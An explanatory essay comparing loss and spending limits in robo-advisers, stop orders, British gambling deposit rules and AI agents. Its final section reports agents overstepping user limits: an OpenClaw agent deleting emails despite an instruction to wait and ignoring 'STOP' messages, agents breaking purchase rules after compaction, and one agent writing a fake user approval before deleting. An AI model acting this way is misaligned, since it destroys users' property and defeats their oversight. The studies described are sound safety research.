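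On either figure, clients in the 20% class sat through most of the crash and missed much of the recovery. Evergreen reports that its own fund also cut shares quickly, from more than 80% of the portfolio to about 20%, but fell by only 13% and gained 6.43% over the year. A rule that sells in a crash can evidently do well if it sells and buys back fast enough. But Evergreen chose which funds to compare, and results from one crash aren't enough to tell whether its fund was better designed or luckier.

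### In defence of the rule

The rule worked in 2020 by its own definition, which was to keep each class's losses within its limit. Nobody had promised clients a full share in a recovery. None of the 23 classes lost more than its limit in the year to 31 March, which ended about a week after the market's lowest point. Clients in the 10% class lost 5.8%, and Alby's two accounts were also within their limits at the end of the calendar year.

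Research also supports the method. Scalable Capital analysed weekly figures for the Dow Jones index of US shares from 1896 to 2015 and found that past returns were almost no help in predicting whether the index would rise or fall the next week. The size of the movements was more predictable, because large ones tended to follow large ones for more than a year. Forecasting risk is therefore more realistic than forecasting prices. The firm also cites a study by Moreira and Muir in which, between 1926 and 2015, US share portfolios that reduced their holdings in turbulent periods earned about two percentage points a year more than portfolios that didn't.

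An average over 90 years includes several long declines, such as those after 1929 and 2007, when selling early avoided losses for many months. In 2020 the fall took about a month, and the recovery began before the estimates had come down. The rule is in effect a bet that turbulence and falling prices will continue together for a while, and a client who chose it for its loss limit may not have known this. In Scalable Capital's backtests covering 2000 to mid-2018, the program cut its shares sharply in two long declines, which ended in 2003 and 2009.

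Scalable Capital also argues that frightened investors often sell near the bottom and stay out for years, and that smaller losses make it easier for them to stay invested. This is consistent with the experiment by Lambrecht and colleagues, in which many of those investing alone fled into cash. The program at least sells only part of the portfolio and has a rule for buying back.

How much this helped in 2020 depends on how many clients would otherwise have panicked and sold, which no one observed. Customers of quirion, another German robo-adviser, mostly held their investments through the March crash and deposited clearly more than they withdrew. For clients like them, the program did some of the selling at low prices that it was supposed to prevent, but it probably helped a client who would otherwise have sold everything on 18 March.

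### The cautious classes in 2022

The market was less dramatic in the year to March 2023, but every class from 3% to 9% still lost more than its limit. The most cautious clients, in the 3% class, lost 7.6% that year after losing 4.1% the year before, a combined loss of 11.4%. The 25% class lost 9.3% in the year to March 2023, so the choice of class made hardly any difference.

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and bonds, the mainstay of cautious portfolios, fell along with shares. The firm was unprepared for this because it had based its forecasts on calmer decades. The value at risk of European government bonds was between 5.6% and 6.8% on all four dates in the white paper. Fixed mixes did no better, and a conservative BlackRock index that the firm uses for comparison lost 8.7%. But the clients in the lowest classes had chosen a specific loss limit, and they lost up to two and a half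 times that amount.

Clients could hardly prove that the firm had broken its promise. A value at risk of 3% allows an occasional year with a larger loss and doesn't limit how large that loss can be. If each year has an independent 5% chance of a breach, two or more breaches in six years should happen about 3% of the time. That looks suspicious, but the 3% class is the worst of 23, so somebody looking for a failure would naturally pick it. A client would need decades of returns to test a one-in-20 promise properly.

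By early 2024 the firm also offered portfolios such as "Weltportfolio Klassisch 60", in which the number appears to be the percentage in shares, though it still ran all 23 value-at-risk classes. Clients can check the percentage in shares in their account, but a value at risk is a forecast that only the firm can calculate. Alby had already closed his account in the 20% class, because it had rarely done better than the one in the 10% class and because he disliked how the firm handled a data breach in 2020.

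### What happens after the fall

A client who says "I can't lose more than 10%" is usually thinking about money they will need at some point, and the program had no way to represent when they would need it. Scalable Capital asked about the investment horizon but measured risk over one year in every class. Someone saving for retirement in 25 years and someone saving for a house deposit in two could both end up in the 10% class, with the same rule for when to sell.

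The person with 25 years to go loses nothing from a fall in March that reverses by December, unless somebody sells in between. The rule did not distinguish a temporary fall from a permanent loss, and by selling it could turn the first into the second. For the house buyer, the rule may be too loose, because it allows a 5% chance of losing more than 10% in any year and the deposit has to be there on a fixed date. That client needed a savings account, and turning them away would have been a better response to "can't" than setting a value-at-risk target.

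## Stop orders on 24 August 2015

Private investors can set a loss limit without a value-at-risk program. The most common kind is a stop order, or stop-loss order, which is an instruction to a broker to sell a share once its price falls to a chosen level. A stop order depends only on the share's price, unlike Scalable Capital's program, which sold when its estimate of risk rose.

Suppose an investor buys a share at $100 and places a stop order at $90, intending to lose no more than 10%. Once the share trades at $90 or below, the stop order becomes a market order, an instruction to sell immediately for whatever buyers will pay. If the price falls gradually, the investor gets about $90, but if the next available price is $72, the broker sells at $72 and the investor loses 28%. The broker has followed the order exactly, because $90 is the price that triggers the sale and the order sets no minimum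 sale price.

A stop-limit order adds a minimum sale price. With a stop at 90 and a limit of 88, the fall to 72 activates the order, but the broker may not accept less than 88, so no sale takes place. If the price recovers to 88 while the order is open, the broker sells at about that price. If it keeps falling, the investor bears the whole loss.

Whoever codes the order also has to decide which price triggers it. Some trading venues use the last sale and others use quoted prices, so the SEC, the American securities regulator, advises investors to ask their broker. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-19* (2016), guidance from the industry's self-regulatory body, brokers may call an order a "stop order" only if an actual trade triggers it. The coder must also choose a baseline, as with the 10% account. An ordinary stop stays at a fixed price, while a trailing stop sells after a set fall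 from the highest price reached, according to SoFi's *Understanding Stop-Loss Orders*.

### The opening minutes

On Monday 24 August 2015, many investors learned that a stop order can sell at a price other than its stop price. Asian and European shares had already fallen sharply. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the summary of a research note in which SEC staff reconstructed the day's events.

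At 9:30, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of big American companies opened 5.2% below Friday's close. It was down 7.8% by 9:35, back above its opening price by 9:40, and down 4.2% at the end of the day. Even in this heavily traded fund, an investor with a stop 3% below Friday's close could not have sold at that level when the market opened, because the price was already below it.

Many individual shares fell much further. In the first 15 minutes, more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies traded at least 10% below Friday's close. Six of the 41 largest companies in the staff's data fell by more than 20%.

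Exchange-traded funds were the worst affected. Such a fund holds a basket of shares or other assets, and investors trade the fund like a share. Its price normally stays close to the value of the basket, because trading firms buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, these firms often could not tell what the basket was worth. By 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there.

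In the NYSE report *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) count 320 exchange-traded products, about one in five, that fell by more than 20%. Late openings can't explain all of these falls. A popular fund of Nasdaq shares traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37, although every share in it had opened on time.

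Exchanges had introduced automatic trading halts after a crash in 2010. If a security's price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds, trading in that security stops for at least five minutes. There were 1,278 of these halts on 24 August, compared with 39 on a typical day. For most large shares and busy funds, the band was 10% either way until 9:45 and 5% after that, so prices could fall faster than they could recover. More than 60% of the halts happened while prices were rising.

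These safeguards did not always work as their wording suggested. Some very large companies fell by 15% or 16% within a minute despite the 10% band, because the method for calculating the bands allowed bigger moves just after the opening. A separate rule would have halted the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 had fallen by 7%. The shares in the index fund had lost 8% at actual trading prices, but the rule never took effect because the published index fell by only 5.2%. The published fall was probably smaller because the index used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on the NYSE.

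Theodore Feight, a financial adviser, had set stops at 15% for his clients. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reports that prices fell straight past the stops and losses reached 30% before he could get out. A client with a 100,000 dollar holding would have kept 70,000 dollars instead of 85,000. His clients lost 5.5 million dollars within three minutes of the opening.

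By midday, prices had mostly returned to their levels before the opening, so clients who had placed no order would have recovered most of the fall. Paul Schatz, another adviser, saw the low prices and tried to buy, but they rebounded before he could type in his orders.

### Whether stop orders deepened the fall

Prices were already about 5% lower before regular trading began, so stop orders did not start the decline. Their effect after that is disputed. One stop order can set off others, and how far this goes depends on the number of buyers.

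Suppose a trade at 90 triggers stop orders to sell 2,000 shares. Buyers want 1,000 shares at 89 and another 1,000 at 84. The second thousand sell at 84, which triggers any stops at 85, and those sales push the price lower. If buyers had wanted all 2,000 shares at 89, the stops at 85 would not have been triggered.

The NYSE focused largely on the sellers. Wilson and colleagues found that the volume of market orders in the first half hour was 6.5 times its July level on the NYSE and 7.7 times on NYSE Arca, a sister exchange that lists most exchange-traded funds. They think many of these orders began as stop orders. The NYSE accepted stop orders at the time and could see that more of them were triggered. Arca didn't accept them, so brokers sent it only the resulting market orders, and the researchers had to infer that many had begun as stop orders.

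Dennis Dick, a trader who spoke for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, considered the stop orders a symptom of a shortage of buyers. CFA Institute's *Did Investor Stop Orders or Liquidity Disincentives Cause Aug ’15 Flash Crash?* (2016) sets out his argument. He thought too many small investors' orders go to firms that trade away from the exchanges, which discourages others from posting offers to buy on the exchanges. Jamil Nazarali of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied that he disagreed with almost everything Dick had said, but he accepted that stop and market orders had added to the volatility.

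In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) tested the two explanations on 926 exchange-traded funds. They compared each fund's trading volume and the number of shares on offer in the order book with those on the four previous Mondays. The quarter of funds with the biggest jumps in volume were seven times as likely to be halted as the quarter with the smallest. The quarter with the biggest drops in the size of the order book were five times as likely to be halted as the quarter with the smallest. Both a rush of trading and a shortage of standing orders evidently mattered.

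Their data do not identify who was trading, so they can't separate stop orders from other sales. Dan Gray of the SEC staff reported at the SEC's *Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee Meeting* (2016) that when halted funds reopened on Arca during the market's fall, more than 90% of the significant unmatched orders were market orders. This is consistent with many stop orders being triggered, but also with many investors panicking and selling by hand. Stop orders very probably made some falls worse, but we can't determine by how much from these figures.

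Frank Hatheway, Nasdaq's chief economist, told the meeting that a market order rests on the assumption that it is small and unrelated to other people's orders. A stop order that meets this condition when it is placed may no longer meet it when it is needed, because a general fall in prices triggers other investors' stops at the same time. The investor cannot check for this because they cannot see the other orders.

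### What exchanges and brokers changed

In December 2015 the NYSE filed a rule change to stop accepting stop orders. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2015), the exchange proposed the change because it wanted simpler order types and because stop orders can worsen volatility and sell at prices far from those quoted. NYSE's *Elimination of Stop and GTC order types* (2016) announced that the NYSE and a smaller sister exchange would cancel all remaining stop orders after the close on 26 February 2016 and reject new ones.

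The same notice said that brokers could still accept stop orders from their clients. Brokers already held the vast majority of these orders, and Nasdaq had not taken them for years. So most investors could keep placing the same order, with the same risk of a sale far below the stop price. But the change put the responsibility on the broker, who deals with the client and can explain the order.

Nazarali said that Citadel had received many questions like "Why didn't my order execute at $20?", some from financial advisers. The confusion is understandable. A customer's stop order did not guarantee a price, but under an NYSE rule headed "'Stop' Constitutes Guarantee", a member firm that agreed to "stop" shares at a price guaranteed a trade at that price.

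These investors noticed the change of meaning only when they saw the sale price. The order form had accepted their number without an error, and in calm markets the sale price was usually close enough to that number to hide the mistake.

In May 2016, FINRA asked brokers to tell clients that stop prices are not guaranteed, and to consider showing a pop-up warning when a client enters a stop order. It also suggested making stop-limit orders the default, so that clients would have to deliberately choose an order without a price limit. Wells Fargo Advisors already had such a pop-up. Its representative told the SEC committee that clients had since moved towards adding limits by about 35%, although most of their stop orders still had none.

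FINRA also suggested preventing stop orders from being triggered around the opening and close. This would have spared many investors the worst prices on 24 August, but in a fall that continued all day, it would have made them sell later, at lower prices. A broker who adopts it is guessing which kind of fall is more likely, and the client should know that.

Brokers now describe stop orders more carefully, though not always clearly. Fidelity's *Stop loss and stop limit orders* says that they "potentially protect" against a fall, and SoFi lists selling for less than intended as a drawback. Charles Schwab's *Help Protect Your Position Using Stop Orders* (2024) says stop orders may help clients obtain "a predetermined entry or exit price". The word "may" keeps this accurate, but a hurried reader could easily misunderstand it in the way Nazarali described. The SEC still publishes a bulletin explaining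 the differences between the order types, *Stop, Stop-Limit, and Trailing Stop Orders*, updated in August 2026.

### Limiting the sale or limiting the loss

Stop orders and stop-limit orders govern what the broker does, but they cannot make anyone buy. A stop order makes the broker sell at any price after a fall. A stop-limit order forbids the broker to sell below a chosen price, even if that means no sale at all.

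A put option does oblige somebody to buy. It gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, the strike price, until a given date. The owner pays a fee, and the option's seller must honour it however far the share has fallen. The table compares the three for an investor who buys a share at 100 dollars. The stop is at 90, the limit is at 88, and the put option has a strike price of 90 and an invented fee of 3 dollars. The figures are what the investor has at the end, assuming the orders and the option last throughout.

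| What the share does | No protection | Stop order | Stop-limit order | Put option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides gradually to 80 | 80 | About 90 | About 90 | 87 |
| Jumps down to 72, then falls to 50 | 50 | 72 | 50 | 87 |
| Jumps down to 72, then recovers to 97 | 97 | 72 | About 88 | 94 |
| Rises to 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 107 |

A stop order works best when a share falls gradually, and it costs nothing when the share rises, so its defenders at the SEC meeting had a good case. Ted Kaufman, a committee member, said that stop orders help people with day jobs sleep at night and cause trouble only a small percentage of the time. Such people cannot watch the market, and a stop-limit order could leave them holding a share that keeps falling while they are at work.

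Only the put option limits the loss in every row. Its owner can also keep the share through the fall and the recovery. The protection depends on the option's seller, or the clearing house behind the seller, being able to pay. It ends on the expiry date, after which the investor has to buy a new option to stay protected, probably at a higher price if markets are turbulent.

The fee counts towards the loss too. With a strike price of 90 dollars and a fee of 3 dollars, the most the investor can lose is 13%. To keep the total to 10%, the strike price minus the fee must be at least 90 dollars. A strike price of 94 dollars would work if the fee were 4 dollars, but the fee rises with the strike price, so the investor may need an even higher strike price.

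If an owner says "I can't lose more than 10%", an AI agent can promise to send a sell order when the price has fallen 10%. To guarantee that the loss stays within 10%, it would have to buy options or keep about nine-tenths of the money in cash. Both cost the owner something even in years when nothing goes wrong, and an owner who knew the cost might decide that a stop order is good enough.

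## Deposit limits in British online gambling

A gambling site can enforce a limit to the penny because it controls every payment into a customer's account and every bet, whereas a broker cannot stop a share price from falling past $90. British sites must offer such limits and let customers choose the amount. Until September 2026, a customer who set a "deposit limit" of £100 at two sites could get two different rules, because the sites defined the term differently.

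### One week under four limits

The Gambling Commission, Britain's gambling regulator, defines four kinds of financial limit in its standard *RTS 12*. Each applies over a set period, such as a day, a week or a month.

- A gross deposit limit caps the money a customer pays into the account.
- A net deposit limit caps deposits minus withdrawals.
- A loss limit caps stakes minus winnings and other returns.
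- A stake limit caps the total amount the customer bets.

Suppose a customer with an empty account and a weekly limit of £100 deposits £100, stakes £100 in total and gets back £150. The customer withdraws £80, which leaves £70 in the account, and then tries to deposit another £50.

| Type of limit | Amount counted so far | What happens to the £50 deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Gross deposit | £100 | The site refuses it |
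| Net deposit | £20 (100 − 80) | The site accepts it |
| Loss | −£50 (100 − 150) | The site accepts it |
| Stake | £100 | The site accepts it, but takes no more bets that week |

Under the gross limit, the customer can still bet the £70 in the account. If they lose it all, they finish the week £20 down, because the £80 is in the bank. Under the net limit, they can pay the £80 back in, lose everything and finish £100 down.

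Someone who says "I can't lose more than £100 a week" is describing a loss limit. Neither deposit limit covers money already in the account, so a customer with £500 of last month's winnings could lose all of it in a week without making a deposit. A stake limit would prevent that, but it also counts money the customer wins and bets again. Someone who places ten £10 bets and gets back £95 has lost only £5 but has reached a stake limit of £100.

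Even a loss limit leaves details for the programmer to settle. A £60 bet placed in January on a race in April is not won or lost until the race is run, so the operator has to decide when the £60 counts toward the limit. The Commission expects operators to explain their choice to customers and suggests that a deposit limit may suit such bets better.

### One name for two rules

The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies psychology to public policy, examined Britain's ten most popular gambling operators in its *Behavioural Audit of Gambling Management Tools* (2024). Four offered only gross deposit limits, three only net ones, and three both. Some had replaced their gross limit with a net one. Six of the ten set-up pages had no short, clear explanation of how the limit worked.

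A customer who expects a gross limit but gets a net one sees no error when the site accepts a deposit they thought it would refuse. The auditors also deposited about 90% of a daily limit at each site, and no operator warned them that they were getting close. Messages appeared only when they tried to exceed the limit.

Explaining the difference between net and gross limits may not be enough for people to understand it. The Gambling Commission's *Exploring consumer journeys using deposit limits* (2025) describes a test in which 916 people received a definition of one type of limit and a short problem. Jane has a limit of £200 a month, deposits £100 and later withdraws £50. She can deposit another £150 under a net limit or £100 under a gross one. Only 43% of those asked about the net limit answered correctly, and 46% of those asked about the gross limit. Yet among those who gave an answer about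 the net limit, 48% rated their confidence at 75% or higher.

The wording may have caused some of the errors. The question asked for Jane's "limit" for the rest of the month but meant her remaining allowance, so £200 is a reasonable answer to the question as worded. But real set-up pages are often no clearer, and most give no worked example.

### What the Commission decided

In October 2025, the Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards* (2025) restricted the term "deposit limit" to gross limits. All operators must offer a gross limit and display it at least as prominently as any other type. They may also offer the other three types. The rules were due to start on 30 June 2026, but the Commission's *Implementation extension for new deposit limit requirements* (2026) gave operators until 30 September to finish the technical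 work, and the rules are now in force.

Williams (2025) explains for the Commission in *Changes to customer-led tools* that operators do not have to move existing customers to a gross limit. A customer who set a net limit when the site called it a "deposit limit" therefore keeps it unless they switch. The site has to change the label, which gives the customer a chance to notice. But the Commission's term for a net limit is "net deposit limit", so the only warning in the label is the added word "net".

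Customers can set daily, weekly and monthly limits at the same time. Under the first draft of the rule, the "lowest" limit would apply. Respondents pointed out that £10 a day is a lower number than £50 a week but allows £70 over seven days. The final version applies the most restrictive limit. With limits of £10 a day and £100 a week, a customer can deposit at most £70 a week, so the weekly limit has no effect.

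The Commission also had to decide when a week begins. If a customer sets a weekly limit on a Wednesday at 3:30pm and the week rolls forward, they have to remember every deposit since the previous Wednesday at 3:30pm to know how much they have left. The Commission considered this too confusing and required fixed periods, such as a calendar week that restarts on Monday. Its original text appeared to rule out rolling periods for every type of limit, but a correction in May 2026 applied the ban only to gross deposit limits.

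A fixed week is easier to follow than a rolling one but less strict. A customer with a £100 weekly limit can deposit £100 late on Sunday and another £100 just after midnight, whereas a rolling week would block the second deposit. Budgets for software agents have the same problem.

### The case for net limits

Some respondents told the Gambling Commission that net limits were misleading and helped operators win back customers' winnings. Others thought net limits were closer to how people budget, since someone who deposits £100 and withdraws £80 has paid in only £20 overall. They added that gross limits could discourage withdrawals. A customer who knows they cannot pay the £80 back in may leave it in the account, where it is easier to bet. This is plausible, and operators could now check it by comparing withdrawals before and after the change.

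Opponents also warned that the extra friction might drive customers to unlicensed sites, and said there was no evidence that gross limits reduce harm more than net ones. The Commission had proposed making the gross limit the default, but concluded that the evidence did not justify this and only required operators to offer it. It defended the rest of the decision by arguing that customers should be able to set the same type of limit at every site.

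This seems a sound reason for giving each name one meaning, whichever limit turns out to be safer, but it does not explain why "deposit limit" should mean the gross limit. The Commission's main reason for that choice was that most operators had long used the term that way.

Some operators and a trade body wanted to call net limits "spend limits". The Gambling Commission refused because people understand "spend" in several ways and the name would not account for winnings that a customer had gambled away. It replaced "spend" with "stake" in its own guidance for a similar reason. It also noted that respondents thought customers understand net limits well, which is hard to reconcile with the 43% in its own survey.

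### How the form changes the number

Even when the customer and the site agree on the type of limit, the design of the form can affect the amount the customer chooses. In 2020 the Behavioural Insights Team tested three forms at bet365, one of Britain's largest gambling operators. It invited 45,000 customers who had no deposit limit to set one, and 1,731 did. The usual form was a drop-down menu with amounts up to £100,000. A second version stopped at £250, and a third had a blank box for customers to type an amount. The team converted weekly and monthly limits into daily ones to compare the results.

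| Form | People who set a limit | Median daily limit | Estimated deposits per person over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu up to £100,000 | 604 | £14.30 | £446 |
| Menu up to £250 | 556 | £8.30 | £426 |
| Blank box | 571 | £7.10 | £361 |

The median limit was equivalent to £100 a week with the usual menu and £50 a week with the blank box. After allowing for a few very large limits, the researchers estimated that both new forms reduced the amount by about 45%. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people's choices to drift towards numbers they have just seen, even irrelevant ones. The reduction was largest among people who chose high limits and absent among those who chose the lowest.

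The differences in deposits could be due to chance. The researchers calculated that detecting an 18% fall would have required about 9,750 people with limits, more than five times as many as they had. Many of the limits were probably too high to affect deposits. The median limit across all three groups was about £250 a month, while the median customer in the whole trial, including those without a limit, deposited £100.

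British online gambling operators must now provide a blank box for the customer's deposit limit. According to Williams, they may not pre-fill it or show a suggested amount in grey. This is probably as close as a form can get to recording the customer's own number.

Suggesting an amount does lower the limits people set, however. In a later online experiment with 2,114 British adults, the Behavioural Insights Team found average limits of £57 to £62 when the form suggested £50, compared with £77 to £80 when it suggested nothing. The researchers recommend such defaults as a protection against harm, but describe their £50 as relatively arbitrary, so the lower limits partly reflect that number rather than the participants' preferences. The case for a default is stronger for very high limits. The team reports that more than a third of customers' limits exceed £50,000, which few people can have meant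 as a budget.

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Remote Interventions* (2022) reports that when the deposit-limit form asked customers to reflect on why they wanted a limit, fewer set one, but those who did chose lower amounts. The team's *Can spending limits in a banking app support safer gambling* (2023) tested limits alongside a complete block on gambling payments. It warns that people already suffering harm from gambling may choose the limit when they would otherwise have chosen the block.

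### Whether limits reduce spending

*Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers* (Heirene and Gainsbury, 2021) found that Australian customers who set a limit reduced their bets and losses compared with those who did not. But these customers chose to set a limit. Some may already have decided to cut down, and others may have just had an unusually expensive month, so their spending might have fallen without one.

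*Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) reports a trial that randomly chose which of 4,328 new customers in Finland would see a prompt to set a deposit limit. The customers mainly played online slot machines. Between 22% and 45% of those who saw a prompt set a limit, depending on when they saw it, compared with 6.5% of those who did not. Over 90 days, however, prompted and unprompted customers lost about the same amount, even among the most active tenth of players.

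The limits blocked some deposits. About half of the people who set a limit after a prompt reached it at least once. But depending on the group, 29% to 41% of all customers with limits later raised or removed them. These customers also lost more than people who had never set a limit. The study covered only one site, so it would have missed any gambling elsewhere.

Prompting everyone to set a limit therefore seems to do little to reduce average losses. A limit may still help people who want one and keep it. *Limit-setting in online gambling* (Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues, 2025) cites Canadian data in which people with limits they could not exceed cut their spending more than people whose limits only triggered a warning, although these people had also chosen which kind of limit to set.

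### A limit that binds the customer

A British customer can lower a deposit limit immediately. To raise it, they must wait at least 24 hours and then confirm that they still want the change. During that time, neither the site's software nor the customer can override the limit. An investor, by contrast, can cancel a stop order whenever the market is open.

The delay gives priority to the limit the customer chose before they started losing. Without it, they could raise the limit on impulse, and the limit would be little more than a reminder. Someone who typed £10 instead of £100 by mistake has to wait only a day to correct it. Because the customer must also confirm the request a second time, an impulsive request lapses if they never come back to it.

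Some respondents wanted a delay of seven days. The Commission replied that 24 hours was adequate and that a longer wait might discourage people from setting limits at all. The right length arguably depends on the period of the limit, because a 24-hour delay fully protects a daily limit but not a weekly or monthly one. Suppose a customer has a weekly limit of £50 that resets on Monday. They reach it on Tuesday evening and ask to raise it to £200. With a 24-hour delay, they can deposit another £150 on Wednesday evening of the same week. With a seven-day delay, the new limit would start only after the reset.

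The Finnish and bet365 studies do not show which delay works better, because they measured different things over different periods. The Finnish site made customers wait seven days, and many still raised or removed their limits. At bet365, where increases took 24 hours and a second confirmation, about one in six people removed their limit within 30 days. Those who removed it lost £248 on average during the 30 days, compared with £79 for those who kept it.

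Customers can also avoid the wait by using another site, because British limits apply to an account with one operator. In the review by Marionneau and colleagues, which covered 30 European countries in 2024, only Germany had a limit that worked across competing operators, set at €1,000 a month. A British gambler who wants to deposit at most £100 a week can set that limit at each of three sites and still deposit £300.

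## Limits that exist only as text in an agent's context

People who use AI agents often set a limit just by typing it into the conversation, as in "ask me before deleting anything". That limit works only if the model reads it and acts on it at every step, because no program checks the agent's actions against it. A British gambling site, by contrast, stores a customer's deposit limit as a number, and its software looks the number up at every deposit.

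A model's context is the text it reads at each step. It contains the standing instructions, the user's messages, descriptions of the available tools, and the results of the agent's actions so far. A model can read only a limited number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* explains that every tool call and its result count towards this limit, so an agent that reads many files eventually approaches it.

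The usual solution is compaction, in which a language model summarises the older part of the conversation and the summary replaces it. *Compaction*, a page in the documentation of the popular open-source agent OpenClaw, says that recent messages stay intact and the full history remains on disk, but the model no longer sees all of it. If the summary leaves out "ask me before deleting anything", the limit still looks as if it is in force because the sentence remains in the saved transcript.

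### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". She wrote that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). Her screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete old emails while she sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, the last "STOP OPENCLAW". She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

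Accounts differ on how much Yue lost. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it reportedly tried to delete emails. One command in the screenshot spared a "keep list", so "entire" may be too strong. Yue diagnosed the cause herself. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but was not sure whether she had missed one.

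*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her calling it a "rookie mistake". That seems harsh, since she had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks, but that inbox was too small to show her what compaction could do.

### The same task, 100 times

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imitated the incident with an inbox of 460 emails. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, and had the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarised it with OpenClaw's summarising prompt. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or a similar phrase that did not authorise any deletion. The researchers used five such phrases to continue each of 20 compacted sessions, giving 100 continuations.

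No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The instruction survived compaction in only 25 sessions, and agents deleted emails in two of those, compared with 28 of the 75 where it disappeared. In the other 47, agents deleted nothing, so an owner would have had no reason to suspect that the instruction was missing.

Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, but the delete tool never checked for approval. In one of the 13 sessions, the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails.

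### How often constraints disappear

Wang and colleagues call such instructions side constraints. A side constraint governs how an agent does a task and applies until the user withdraws it or its scope ends. The researchers distinguish five kinds and wrote three examples of each.

| Kind | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Draft emails but let the user send them |
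| Information | What it may reveal or pass on | Never write the user's phone number in a file |
| Process | How it reaches a result | Search the web before every answer |
| Preference | Which of several valid options it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of its replies | Use bullet points only |

For the main test, the researchers added one constraint, introduced by "For the rest of this session", to the first user message of a history about 100,000 tokens long. They used 50 histories from each of three sources: agents using tools, an agent doing online research, and ordinary chats. They tested each of 15 constraints in every history, for 750 tests per source. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the constraint was still in the compacted text. Its verdicts matched a human's on all 50 examples they both checked.

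The study compared two summarising prompts. Anthropic's general prompt asks for anything that would help continue the task, while the Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, has a section for constraints and preferences.

| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which selects words to keep | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
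| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

These figures average 17% but vary widely. Summaries by the three open models kept about 9% of the constraints, and those by GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50%, even though its histories were more than twice as long. Keeping only the last five turns was almost bound to fail, because the constraint was in the first message. The chat results may also understate how often constraints are kept. The researchers made each history by joining an average of 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as out of date.

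Compaction was little better at preserving real constraints. The researchers took 126 constraints from GitHub software projects, along with the records of the agents that had worked under them, and no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. A model working from the compacted records still chose the compliant option 80% to 86% of the time, perhaps because the rest of the record reflected the constraint.

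In a test with six constraints and real tool calls, by contrast, compliance depended heavily on whether the sentence stating the constraint was in the context. The model complied 28% of the time when it had never been given the constraint and 32% when the constraint came before compaction. It complied 73% of the time with the full, uncompacted history and 99.7% when the researchers added the sentence after the summary. A long context therefore weakens an instruction even while the instruction is still present.

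Larger models keep more of the user's constraints when the context is compacted. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real programming sessions containing 269 user constraints. Of these, 81% survived the next compaction. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a summariser keeps what the agent needs to continue, and the agent can continue without a prohibition. An agent can also recover what it is building from its files, whereas a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

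Repeated compaction makes this worse because each summary draws on the previous one. In a separate programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary was missing an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth was missing 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51 rules per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73, even though the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints.

Compaction can also remove spending limits. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule against purchases above 100 dollars and then asked them to make one. None broke the rule while it was in the context, but after compaction they broke it in nine of 21 runs (43%). The summaries in this test were deliberately short. Compaction had much less effect on rules against things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Models aren't trained to enforce a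 particular user's budget, so that limit depends entirely on the text in the context.

### Keeping the sentence in view

Users can slightly improve the odds that an instruction is retained through wording and timing. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, Wang and colleagues found that calling an instruction "an important constraint" raised retention in tool-using sessions from 24% to 38%. Repeating the instruction also helped, but the benefit levelled off at around 30 repeats, more than most people would tolerate. Telling the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint raised retention in the chats from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.

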